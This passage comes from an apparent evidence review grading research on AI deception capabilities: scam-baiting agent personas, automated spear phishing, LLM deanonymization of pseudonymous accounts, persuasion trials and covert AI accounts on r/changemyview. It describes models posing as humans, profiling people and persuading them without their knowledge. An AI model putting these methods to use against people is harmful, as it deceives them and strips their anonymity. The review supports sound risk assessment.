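The paper's most serious gap for judging persona maintenance is the missing breakdown of how conversations ended. A scammer might have stopped writing after seeing through the persona, or after finding a more promising victim. Reviewers closed some conversations. The system also halted a conversation if a scammer tried to move two personas with the same first name to WhatsApp, because the 37 personas shared eight accounts there. A four-day conversation could therefore have ended because the deception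 failed or because the researchers stopped it while the deception was still working.

In most conversations, scammers asked questions to test whether the persona was genuine, and some asked outright whether they were writing to a real person. Others wrote "alaye", a codeword that Nigerian scammers use to recognise one another and avoid wasting time on a fellow scammer. The agent asked what the word meant, as a real victim might have done.

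In early trials by Spokoyny and colleagues with OpenAI models and Llama 3, the replies were often wordy and unnatural, and some scammers asked whether they were talking to an AI. The researchers switched to DeepSeek-V3 and later to Kimi K2, open models that wrote more naturally and refused less often. The researchers don't report how many scammers still suspected a machine.

### The 2026 talk

Daniel Spokoyny and Nikolai Vogler have since founded a company, BeeSafe AI, with the security researcher Ariana Mirian. Mirian, who is not an author of the paper, presented the research at the BSides Las Vegas conference on 3 August 2026. According to SC Media's *Talk to the LLM*, she described more than 1,000 conversations that lasted seven or eight days on average. In about two thirds of cases the scammer wanted to move to another platform, typically after about 25 exchanges, and the request for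 money came after about 60.

Most of these figures are so close to the paper's that the two sets of conversations may overlap. The talk is therefore better evidence that the team continued its work than that another team would get the same result. SC Media's account also doesn't report how often scammers became suspicious, conversations were abandoned or humans corrected the agents. In Y Combinator's *BeeSafe AI*, a company profile from the start-up's investor, the founders claim tens of thousands of conversations with scammers, but they are addressing potential customers and don't say how long the conversations lasted.

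Mirian said that most of the scammers were still human, which matters because two chat programs could exchange messages for weeks without deceiving anybody. There are signs that this is changing. One scammer in the Chatterbox study accidentally sent the persona a request, meant for a language model, to improve a sentence.

### Willing and wary counterparts

The scammers had no obligation to reply, unlike the volunteers in the seven-day test. They were also experienced in deception, which should make them better than most people at noticing an invented life story.

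The scammers wanted the conversation to continue. They sent twice as many messages as they received, and many changed their plans when a persona refused their preferred app. Spokoyny and colleagues acknowledge that the system exploits this motivation when it offers them alternatives.

How much doubt a person will tolerate depends on what they could gain or lose. In an invented example, a scammer takes $2,000 from one in twenty real targets, and another week of chat costs $20 in labour. A real target is then worth $100 on average, so another week pays off if the chance that the target is real is above 20%. A scammer who is 75% sure that the persona is fake should keep chatting, because there is still a 25% chance that the target is real.

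Suppose a finance officer would gain the company $500 by dealing with a genuine new supplier but lose $50,000 to a fraudulent one. Continuing makes sense only if the chance of fraud is below about 1%. A single contradiction in the supplier's story might lead the officer to end the conversation, while the scammer would keep talking despite a similar contradiction.

Long conversations are therefore weaker evidence than they appear that scammers believe the agent is a real person. A scammer in week six may doubt this but still think the chance of a payout is worth a few messages.

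The role of victim also leaves room for mistakes. A lonely person who knows little about investing can be vague, slow or confused without arousing much suspicion, and those traits may even encourage a scammer. An agent posing as a recruiter or supplier would have to answer questions about an employer or a product, and the target could check the answers.

The Chatterbox agent tried to find out how scammers took money and moved victims between platforms. The scammer disclosed at least one relevant detail, such as a web link, a cryptocurrency address or a payment account, in 16.9% of all conversations and in 36.9% of those that had moved to WhatsApp. But scammers have to disclose an account to receive money, so the agent had to keep them talking and ask some questions, whereas an agent committing fraud must get its target to act against their own interests.

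The system also never tried to revive a conversation after the scammer stopped writing. The researchers set this rule to avoid bothering people who had chosen to leave, but it left one of the harder parts of pursuing a goal over time untested.

An agent's ability to do the routine work of a long deception probably transfers to other targets. With human reviewers, an agent can follow a correspondence for weeks, reply at believable times and keep the same identity across apps. The models for all of Chatterbox's conversations cost only about $2 a day, excluding the reviewers' time, and an attacker would benefit from the same savings. This doesn't show that a wary target would believe the persona, and the paper doesn't measure how often the personas contradicted themselves.

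### When a model plays the victim

In simulated scams between models, the victim rarely gives in. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*, generated 18,648 dialogues in English and Chinese, covering ten types of fraud. Each of eight models played the scammer against every model, including itself. The scam succeeded in 4.1% of the Chinese dialogues and 5.4% of the English ones, while the victim explicitly identified it in 37.9% and 32.6%, respectively. The other dialogues ended undecided or broke down, usually because of a model's safety rules. The researchers had excluded OpenAI's GPT models, which refused to play a scammer.

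Yuan and colleagues warn against treating their success rates as estimates of real-world scams, so the rates do not show that people resist about 95% of such attempts. In English, scammers succeeded against Qwen-Max in 16.5% of dialogues but against DeepSeek-R1 in 0.8%, though both models played the same role. They also succeeded against Qwen-Max nearly twice as often in English as in Chinese. These differences suggest that the success rate depends far more on the choice of model and language than on anything about human victims.

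A model has no loneliness for a scammer to exploit and no debts that make a quick profit tempting. Its training text includes many descriptions of scams, and its developers have trained it to be careful with sensitive information. Yuan and colleagues also tell the model playing the victim, in the sample instructions they print, not to provide real sensitive details. This probably makes a model harder to deceive than many people are.

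Other features make a model easier to scam than a person. A model has no savings, so it loses nothing by agreeing to a payment. In one dialogue that the researchers counted as a success, the victim only said it would make a small deposit. Sycophancy probably also makes a model more willing to agree. Since these biases push in opposite directions, no simple correction would turn a model's resistance into an estimate of a person's.

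The simulated scams were also short. Yuan and colleagues stopped each dialogue after ten turns, or about 20 messages, whereas in Chatterbox's conversations cryptocurrency addresses and payment-app accounts typically appeared only after 70 or more. The tactics differed accordingly:

| Tactic | Simulated scams in English | Real scams in Chatterbox |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 78.5% | 6.7% |
| Rapport or appeals to liking | 20.2% | 95.7% |

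The two teams classified tactics differently, and Spokoyny and colleagues deliberately avoided urgent scams, so the contrast partly reflects those choices. Even so, a model's refusal of a hurried request from a stranger is little evidence of how a person would respond to a friend of three weeks. Nearly half of the participants in the study by Gressel and colleagues did what the agent asked after only a week of contact, though the request was harmless.

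### Grade for a willing counterpart

There is moderate evidence that an agent can keep a persona for weeks with a willing counterpart if people check its replies. One study recorded this directly with real scammers, although most of its conversations were much shorter. Mirian's talk doesn't raise the grade to high because she works with two of the study's authors. The separate five-month deployment doesn't raise it either because its conversations averaged only about seven messages.

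The claim gets a low grade for an agent without human checks, because Spokoyny and colleagues don't report how often reviewers rescued a conversation. It has not been demonstrated when the other person is wary.

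## Researching targets and writing tailored messages

Two research teams and a security company have measured how well language models can research people or write messages tailored to them. Neither the seven-day test nor Chatterbox required an agent to research a person before writing to them.

### Profiles of named people

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested a tool that automates both researching targets and writing tailored messages. OpenAI's GPT-4o searched the web for a named person, usually read two to five sources, and compiled a profile of the person's work, interests and colleagues. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote an email based on the profile. Both models date from 2024. A journal published a revised version of the paper in 2026 as *Evaluating Large Language Models'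 Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*.

Heiding and colleagues scored the profiles themselves and report that 88% were accurate, meaning the information was correct and sufficient. Another 8% described the right person but had limited information, and 4% described somebody else. These percentages fit counts of 45, 4 and 2 among the 51 profiles behind the AI-written emails. The 95% interval for the accurate share is about 77% to 94%.

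An attacker would often have a harder task. Participants had given their affiliation and field when they signed up, and the tool used both, which made it easy to find the right person even when the name was common. People at universities also tend to have public pages about their work. In their discussion, Heiding and colleagues contrast the 88% with "only 25%" a year earlier, but the 25% is the share of emails that needed no editing in 2023, and they have no profile scores from that year.

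The three-level scale also doesn't count false statements, so a mostly correct profile with one invented detail could still reach the top level. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of the field, found more than 20 papers that named fabrication as a main concern, but only one that had measured it in the finished output of an OSINT system. That paper reported a rate of 4%.

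That 4% is a share of statements, and only by coincidence equals the share of profiles that were about the wrong person. At that rate, if errors are independent, a profile with 25 statements has a 64% chance of containing at least one false one (1 − 0.96²⁵). This may not matter for a single email, since the writer can use just two or three details. An agent that draws on the same profile for weeks is more likely to mention a false statement eventually.

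The review also covers an evaluation in which experts judged draft intelligence reports. The evaluation found no model adequate for complex attribution, which means establishing who was behind an action. Incidents in which agents researched open-source maintainers don't provide an error rate either.

### Finding the person behind an account

A harder task is to work out who is behind a pseudonymous account. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested this with newer models. (Simon Lermen also worked on the phishing study.) The paper reports recall, the share of people the system identifies correctly, and precision, the share of its guesses that are right. Limiting guesses to high-confidence matches can raise precision, but it lowers recall.

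In the first set of tests, an agent received a description of a person, compiled from their posts or an interview, and searched the web to work out who they were. Each search cost $1 to $4.

| People to identify | Number | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users of the forum Hacker News | 338 | 226 | 25 | 86 | 67% | 90% |
| Academics on Reddit | 25 | 13 | 5 | 7 | 52% | 72% |
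| Reddit users discussing careers | 36 | 9 | 1 | 26 | 25% | 90% |
| Scientists in published interviews | 33 | 9 | 2 | 22 | 27% | 82% |

(The printed counts for Hacker News add up to 337.)

The researchers needed to know each person's real identity to check the results, so they chose forum users who had already revealed it, most of them by linking to their LinkedIn page. A language model then removed the users' names, usernames and personal web addresses, but left in institutions, interests and the names of acquaintances. These users were not hiding their identities, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts.

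The interviewed scientists come closest to real targets. Anthropic had published 125 interviews about how scientists use AI, with some identifying details removed, and the agent tried to identify 33 of the interviewees. It named 11 people. The researchers judged nine of these matches correct, but had no list of names to check them against. That is a recall of 27%, with an interval from about 15% to 44% because so few people were tested. Lermen and colleagues write that they found 50% more matches than Tianshi Li, who had earlier identified six scientists from the same interviews. But Li tried only 24, so Li's success rate was almost the same, at 25%. The two separate attempts suggest that an agent can identify about a quarter of such people, although both relied on the researchers' own judgement of the matches.

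The second set of tests used fixed pools of accounts instead of the open web, which allowed a much larger scale. In the main test, the system started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 active Hacker News users. Language models summarised what each account revealed about its owner, a similarity search shortlisted 100 accounts per person, and further models chose the best candidate and gave a confidence score. For comparison, the researchers adapted a 2008 method that had linked anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews, using it to compare fixed attributes such as employers, cities and programming languages.

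| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted 2008 method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Similarity search alone | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Similarity search and reasoning models | 54.2% | 45.1% |

With nearly a thousand people to identify, chance can't explain differences this large. The exact figures are less certain, because elsewhere in the paper Lermen and colleagues report a recall of 33.0%, not 45.1%, for what appears to be the same method, pool and precision, and they don't explain the discrepancy.

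Recall also depends heavily on how much a person has written. In another test, the researchers split the film comments of 9,781 Reddit users into two artificial accounts each and had the system match them. At 90% precision, it matched 8.5% of users overall, 3.1% of those whose two accounts had only one film in common, and 48.1% of those whose accounts shared ten or more.

Lermen and colleagues accept that their tests may overstate recall, but they argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to ordinary users. Even if it does, lower recall would reduce precision. The agent made 226 correct and 25 wrong guesses about Hacker News users. If the users had been more cautious and the agent had made only 50 correct guesses and the same 25 wrong ones, a third of its guesses would have been wrong.

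Precision also falls when many of the people have no account in the pool. Let π be the share who do have one, T the share of those whom the system matches correctly, M the share of those whom it matches wrongly, and F the share of people without an account for whom it names somebody anyway. Then

precision = πT ÷ (πT + πM + (1 − π)F).

Lermen and colleagues report that even if only one person in 10,000 has a match, the system could identify at least 9% of those who do, at 90% precision. To reach that precision, it could wrongly name a match for no more than about one in a million of the people who have none. The test included only 5,000 such people. Even if the system had made no errors on them, this would show only that its error rate is probably below about one in 1,700, and at that rate fewer than 2% of its guesses would be right. The claim may be true, but the test was too small to establish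 it.

The same caution applies to the projections for larger pools. The researchers extended the trend from pools of up to 89,000 accounts to estimate recall of about 45% among a million candidates and 27% among 100 million, both at 90% precision.

### One email in four versions

Heiding and colleagues measured whether people click on the emails their tool writes. They recruited 101 people through university campuses and mailing lists and offered each a $5 gift card or donation. They then randomly assigned them to four groups, each of which received a different kind of email.

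| Email | Clicked the link | Click-through rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic scam mail | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4–29% |
| Written by human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35–72% |
| Fully automated | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35–71% |
| Automated with human help | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37–73% |

The counts given here match the percentages in the journal version. Elsewhere the paper swaps the sizes of the two AI groups, giving 25 people for fully automated mail and 26 for the other group, but the 53.8% it reports for fully automated mail is impossible with 25 people.

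The automated emails did better than the generic scam. If the two kinds were equally effective, a gap this large would occur in about one experiment in 400. The true gap probably lies between 17 and 61 percentage points.

The evidence that AI performs "on par" with human experts is much weaker. The two rates are almost identical, but with about 25 people in each group, the true difference could be as much as 26 percentage points in either direction. The human benchmark was also unusual because the researchers wrote the expert email themselves and sent the same one to everyone in the group. By mistake, 11 of the 24 copies contained an oversized link. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the other 13. Heiding and colleagues note that this may be chance, but the oversized link could also have inflated the human score.

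The tool had researched every recipient individually, while the expert email relied only on the fact that they all studied or worked at universities, yet both drew the same share of clicks. About 40% of those in the two AI groups said that personal details made the email more trustworthy, against about 20% in the expert group, but this made no visible difference to what people did. The experiment is good evidence that a relevant, well-written email gets more clicks than generic spam, but it provides no evidence that researching each individual adds anything. Whether personalisation makes an argument more persuasive is a separate question that needs larger experiments.

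Human help made little difference either. Two of the researchers could correct each email in the fourth group before the tool sent it. They changed the research in 8% of cases and the text in 48%, usually by no more than a few words. Nobody edited the emails in the fully automated group, but people had written and extensively tested the model's instructions.

The participants had little reason for suspicion, because they had agreed to receive what the researchers called targeted marketing emails and so expected messages that fitted their interests. On the other hand, some may never have opened the email. In the 2024 version, Heiding and colleagues report that only 60 of the 101 participants showed any activity after signing up, and they suggest that the real click-through rates might therefore be higher. But they counted everyone who clicked as active, and everyone else only if they claimed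 the gift card or donation within a week. Dividing the 44 clicks by 60 would give 73%, which is too high because it leaves out people who read the email and ignored it.

No spam filter blocked an AI-written email during the experiment, but better filters might have stopped many of them. When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet how suspicious each one was, it flagged all 51, including those it had written itself. GPT-4o flagged only 15%. Claude flagged none of the 18 legitimate emails in the test, but that sample is too small to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 18%.

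### What the cost claim assumes

Heiding and colleagues put the cost of a fully automated email at about five cents, including four cents for the models. When people checked the tool's work, they spent an average of 2 minutes 41 seconds on each email, compared with about 34 minutes when doing everything by hand. The researchers therefore claim that AI saves 92% of the time. The manual figure comes from two of the researchers, who worked through four targets.

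Their best-known economic claim, that AI makes phishing up to 50 times as profitable, depends on several numbers that nobody observed in the experiment:

- A successful attack earns $136, according to industry estimates.
- In the middle scenario, 2.35% of clicks lead to a payoff. This is the median rate at which legitimate online marketing turns visitors into customers.
- An automated email takes one minute of human time, and an expert's email takes 30.
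- Turning a click into money takes no time at all.

On these assumptions, an automated email earns 0.538 × 0.0235 × $136, or about $1.72. An expert's email earns almost exactly the same, so nearly all the difference in profit comes from the assumption that an attacker can send 60 automated emails an hour but only two expert ones.

Thirty minutes is roughly the time needed to research one person and write to them individually, but the 54% click-through rate comes from a single email that the experts wrote for everybody. Spread over 24 recipients, half an hour is 75 seconds each. At the global average wage of $2.25 an hour, the expert's profit would then be about $80 an hour instead of the $1.20 in the paper. The figure for the automated tool is $98.

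Heiding and colleagues argue, reasonably, that a single email works only for a small group of similar people, and that writing a new one for every kind of recipient would be expensive. Their tool would then save money mainly in campaigns against large and varied groups, which they did not test. They also estimate that the tool costs about $16,000 to build, so an attacker would need roughly 2,800 to 46,000 targets to recover that money, depending on how many clicks lead to a payoff.

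The multiple of 50 is sensitive to small changes in the assumptions because the expert's assumed profit is close to zero. At the global average wage, the paper's hourly profits give a ratio of about 82 in the middle scenario and 36 in the most favourable one.

### The 54% figure credited to Microsoft

The 54% result is now widely attributed to Microsoft. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2025* gives a click-through rate of 54% for automated phishing emails against 12% for "standard attempts", and adds that AI could raise profits by up to 50 times. All three figures match those in the study Heiding and colleagues posted in 2024. Microsoft published its report on 16 October 2025, according to its announcement, *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025).

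Microsoft almost certainly took the figure from Heiding and colleagues rather than measuring it independently. It doesn't name the study in the passage, but it attaches an endnote, whereas it labels nearby charts of its own data with the internal source. Treating Microsoft and Heiding and colleagues as two sources would count the same 52 people twice.

The number's origin became harder to see as others repeated it. A Microsoft summary presents the 54% as a headline statistic, beside results from monitoring 15.9 billion attempts to create accounts. PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often than human ones* credits the finding to Microsoft and changes its meaning. The factor of 4.5 compares AI-written emails with a generic scam. The AI-written emails did no better than the email human experts wrote for the same experiment.

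### A much larger test with a much lower rate

Hoxhunt, a company that trains employees to recognise phishing, has compared AI-written and human-written messages since 2023. In *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* (2025), it reports how often employees of its customers clicked the link in a simulated attack. (A red team is a group of people who attack an organisation in order to test it.)

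| Round | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.9% | 4.2% |
| November 2024 | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| March 2025 | 2.78% | 2.25% |

In March 2025 the AI messages were about 24% more effective in relative terms (2.78 ÷ 2.25 ≈ 1.24). That sounds much more dramatic than the absolute difference, which was 0.53 percentage points, or about one additional click for every 190 messages.

Hoxhunt sent 70,000 AI-written messages in that round, which puts their click rate between about 2.7% and 2.9% if clicks were independent. It doesn't say how many human-written messages it sent, but more than about 3,200 would make a gap of this size unlikely to be chance. Hoxhunt has millions of users, so it may well have sent many more.

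The bigger problem is that Hoxhunt's agent both invented new attacks and improved attacks that people had written, and the company doesn't separate the results. Part of the AI score may therefore come from human ideas with AI editing. Hoxhunt also doesn't report assigning employees at random to the AI and human messages. It sells the agent and advertises it on the same page as the results.

Hoxhunt claims that AI improved by 55% relative to humans between 2023 and 2025, a figure it gets by adding the AI's 31% disadvantage in 2023 to its 24% advantage in 2025. Over that period, the click-through rate for AI messages fell slightly, from 2.9% to 2.78%, while the rate for human messages nearly halved. Hoxhunt warns against directly comparing the failure rates from these two rounds, because the first used single instructions to an older version of ChatGPT and the later ones used agents. The change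 from November 2024 to March 2025 is more informative, with the AI rate rising from 2.1% to 2.78% while the human rate barely changed.

The 54% and the 2.8% can both be right, because the studies were set up differently. Heiding and colleagues wrote to volunteers who were expecting relevant emails, whereas Hoxhunt's recipients were employees in a programme that regularly sends them fake attacks and teaches them to report these. Heiding and colleagues also researched each person on the web, while Hoxhunt's agent received only basic facts such as the person's role and country. The setting mattered a great deal even for human-written messages, which drew clicks from 54% of recipients in Heiding and colleagues' study and 2.25% in Hoxhunt's, a 24-fold difference.

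So neither percentage is the chance that a particular person will fall for an AI-written email. A click is also only the first step towards harm. In the university experiment, the link led to a survey, and the researchers did not measure how many people would have entered a password or sent money.

### Three separate grades

There is moderate evidence that an agent can find the right person when it already knows their name, affiliation and field. It did so in about 49 of 51 cases. The evidence that the resulting profiles are accurate is low-grade, because the tool's developers scored the profiles themselves and there is little data on how often complete OSINT systems fabricate information.

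The evidence for identification at scale has a moderate grade for people who have left many personal details in their posts. The samples are large and the correct identities are known, but the accounts belonged to people who had openly identified themselves. The grade is low for people who are trying to stay anonymous, because the evidence consists mainly of a few dozen interviews whose matches nobody can confirm. Success among millions of candidates is only an extrapolation.

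There is moderate evidence that a single tailored email, produced with full automation, gets more clicks than generic scam mail. The evidence that AI equals or beats human writers is graded low, because one of the two comparisons is too small and the other comes from a company that sells the product. These grades don't apply to the models of late 2026.

None of the three grades applies to a sustained operation. Lermen and colleagues did not contact anyone, and the email studies ended with whether the recipient clicked. No agent had to answer a reply, explain how it knew something about the recipient, or keep its story consistent the next day.

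## Persuasion experiments with paid participants and with unwitting forum users

Unlike the email studies, persuasion experiments measure what a model can do once the other person replies. They have far more participants than the fraud studies, so they can detect much smaller effects, but each contact usually lasts only minutes.

### AI against champion debaters and professional fundraisers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people recruited and paid through the survey site Prolific. The team, mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, ran the experiments between October 2025 and May 2026.

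In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then randomly paired them with a human or an AI persuader for a text chat, typically six exchanges over 14 minutes, and they rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics. A persuader's effect is the difference, in scale points, between the final agreement of the participants it was paired with and that of the control group.

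| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy proposals, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their coaching consisted of two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old chats. Their improvement afterwards was small enough to be due to chance. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was higher than the AI's average.

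The fourth experiment measured an action instead of an opinion. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. After chatting for about ten minutes, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6p per person and the AI an extra 21.3p.

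Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anything from 1.5p to 11.6p. If the AI's lead stays at the measured 14.7p, the ratio could range from about two to 11. The lead is much more certain, with a 95% interval of 11.3p to 18.1p.

Of the large trials described here, this one comes closest to showing that a model can get strangers to give money. But the money was a £1 bonus for taking part, and the cause was genuine. In the experiment with the £97 lottery prize, talking to ChatGPT as an adviser did not change how much people gave.

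An older model, Llama 3.1 405B, also did less well on a different measure in *This House Debates AI*. It won 51.2% of 100 formal debates against 20 experienced human debaters and ranked sixth of 21. Independent raters decided who had argued better, so the win rate doesn't measure whether anyone changed their mind.

### Why the AI won, and what a disguise would cost it

The AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply in under a second, while the elite debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues held some of the AI persuaders to roughly the debaters' length and speed, and the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared (estimated difference 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6).

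The researchers attribute the AI's lead to the number of checkable factual claims it made. The unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation and the slowed AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Whether the claims were true mattered little, and the share of false claims was almost unrelated to participants' sense that their partner had lied (r = 0.05).

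The number of claims probably isn't the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' count by about 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, which implies a total of roughly 4.6. The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims but was no more persuasive, so the debaters' claims must have been more persuasive individually, or the debaters must have relied on something else as well. The experiment also changed the length and speed of replies together. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that a long, instant reply leaves people less time to think of objections.

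The result of the slowdown is the most relevant to deception, because no human chat partner types 294 words in a second. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was human or ask them to guess, but did ask how human-like the partner seemed. The slowed AI scored 7.5 points higher on that question than the unrestricted AI. So the features that gave the AI its advantage also made it seem less human, and an agent posing as a human in a chat would have to give up most of them.

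Even when slowed, the AI was as persuasive as coached champion debaters, and an operator can run many copies at once. An agent might keep more of its advantage in email or on a forum, where long, carefully prepared messages look normal.

One conversation has limited lasting effect. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted everyone again, and 2,782 participants from the first three experiments answered, typically ten months after their chat. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new gift about four and a half months later. A deception over several weeks would involve repeated contact, and the researchers leave to future work whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

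The evidence that a model can persuade someone in one conversation gets a high grade, because these experiments measured this directly in thousands of people. The grade covers text chats about policy and small donations, with adults who had agreed to take part. The evidence that AI persuades better than expert humans gets a moderate grade. It comes from one sound project in which most of the human professionals were debaters or employees of a single fundraising firm, and the AI's lead depends on writing faster and at greater length than any person could. Experienced salespeople and fraudsters, who might do better, did not take part.

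### How much personal information adds

The largest test of personalisation was an earlier project with the same lead researcher. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. In some conversations, the model received the participant's initial opinion and their reasons for it beforehand. Other versions also used nine facts about each person, such as age, gender and party, to train the model or choose its replies.

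The same experiments varied the models, their training and their instructions, so it is possible to compare personal information with other ways of making a model more persuasive:

| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Using personal information | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing each reply with a second model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.32 |
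| Holding a conversation instead of showing one written message | 2.94 to 3.60 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by about 8.3 points, so personal information added roughly a twentieth to that. No way of using it added more than one point. Telling models to use facts added five times as much as personal information did, but it made some models less truthful. The share of the newer GPT-4o's claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

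The 0.43 points for personal information are only the benefit of knowing a few things about someone in advance. With or without a profile, a model learns about the person from what they type and can adapt its arguments, so the small figure doesn't mean that tailoring is useless.

Other researchers have reported larger benefits. Francesco Salvi and colleagues gave GPT-4 demographic details about its opponents in online debates. According to *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), the model was then more persuasive than a human in about two thirds of trials. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, note that its advantage shrank without those details. The two-thirds figure compares a personalised model with a person, so it doesn't by itself measure the effect of personalisation.

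The wider literature is also split on whether tailoring makes messages more persuasive. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites work in which messages tailored to personality or values beat generic ones, but also large studies in which targeting added little to a strong generic message. The strength of the generic message may explain part of the disagreement, since it is easier to improve a weak message by tailoring it than one already full of relevant arguments. There is also less evidence than the volume of discussion suggests. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly used personalisation.

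*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports that personalised appeals for donations raised more than generic ones in its second study but not in its first. Appeals written for the wrong kind of recipient consistently raised less than generic ones. An agent that researches people by itself will sometimes describe the wrong person or invent a detail, and those errors could cancel a small average gain from personalisation.

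The persuasion trials all concern opinions and gifts to charity, for which a few facts about age or politics are at best mildly useful. A deceiver also uses personal information to explain why a stranger is writing and to make the persona credible. Mentioning a colleague's name or a recent talk might help a great deal with that, even if it did nothing for an argument about housing policy. The trials do not test this use, and in the click-through experiment by Heiding and colleagues, researched details brought no visible gain.

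The evidence that personalisation makes a conversation slightly more persuasive is moderate-grade. The 2025 trials would justify a higher grade for policy arguments alone, but results elsewhere are too inconsistent. The evidence that personalisation makes a conversation much more persuasive is low-grade.

### AI accounts on r/changemyview

Paid participants know they are in some kind of study, but the users of r/changemyview, a Reddit debating forum with almost four million members, did not know they were in one. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's view, even partly, the poster awards it a symbol called a delta.

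Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich used AI accounts to reply to such posts. They reported the results in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an extended abstract without authors' names. The system randomly assigned each post one of three kinds of reply. The first used only the text of the post. For the second, a model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and inferred their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, and other models used these inferences to write the reply. The third came from a model trained on earlier comments that had won deltas.

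For every post, the models drafted 16 replies and another model chose the best. A researcher reviewed each comment for harmful content, and the system posted it after a delay, usually around 15 minutes. The abstract doesn't report how many comments the reviewers rejected or how often the inferred traits were correct.

| Kind of comment | Earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% |
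| AI, from the post alone | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| AI, trained on successful comments | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human | 2.7% | 2–3% |

Personalisation made a difference of 1.2 percentage points. The intervals are consistent with groups of about 160 posts each, and at that size the true difference could be anywhere from about −7 to +10 points. The result is therefore compatible with the tiny effect in the 2025 trials, a considerable benefit or a modest harm.

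The gap between AI and human comments is much too large to be chance, but the two groups aren't directly comparable. The system assigned posts at random to the three kinds of AI reply, whereas people chose which posts to answer. The human figure also covers all direct replies to a post, including hasty ones, while each AI comment was the best of 16 drafts. The researchers also compared the AI with individual users, and its personalised replies did better than 98% of experienced users who had already won at least 30 deltas.

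The abstract covers 1,061 posts, but the researchers discarded the more than half that later disappeared from the forum, which left 478. If posts by people who never engaged with the replies were more likely to disappear, the remaining posts would overstate the AI's success. About 70 of the 478 replies earned a delta. Even if every reply to a discarded post had failed, the overall rate would be 6.6%, still more than twice the human figure.

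### Why the results remain a draft

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended. In April the CMV Mod Team made it public in *META* (2025), objecting because nobody had consented and the forum bans undisclosed AI. The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study impossible, and that they had checked every comment for harm. The secrecy helped make the data reliable, as in any field experiment.

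Other objections do weaken the data. According to the CMV Mod Team, the ethics commission had approved "values based arguments", but the researchers switched to personalised ones during the experiment without consulting it again. The abstract describes the study as preregistered and doesn't mention a change. If the researchers switched after posting the first comments, the results could mix two designs. Forum users also asked how the researchers knew that the posters were human, and some of the posters may not have been.

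The university's ethics commission formally warned the lead researcher but told the moderators that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. Within days of the moderators' announcement, however, the university told 404 Media that the results would not be published (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). By then, Reddit's chief lawyer was considering legal action.

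As a result, the findings never went through peer review, and outsiders cannot recalculate them. Reddit later allowed the moderators to release an archive of the AI comments. Jaidka and Ahmed analysed it and found that it doesn't record which comments were personalised or which model wrote them. The anonymous researchers' own account is therefore the only source for the success rates in the table.

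### Accounts that lasted and personas that may not have

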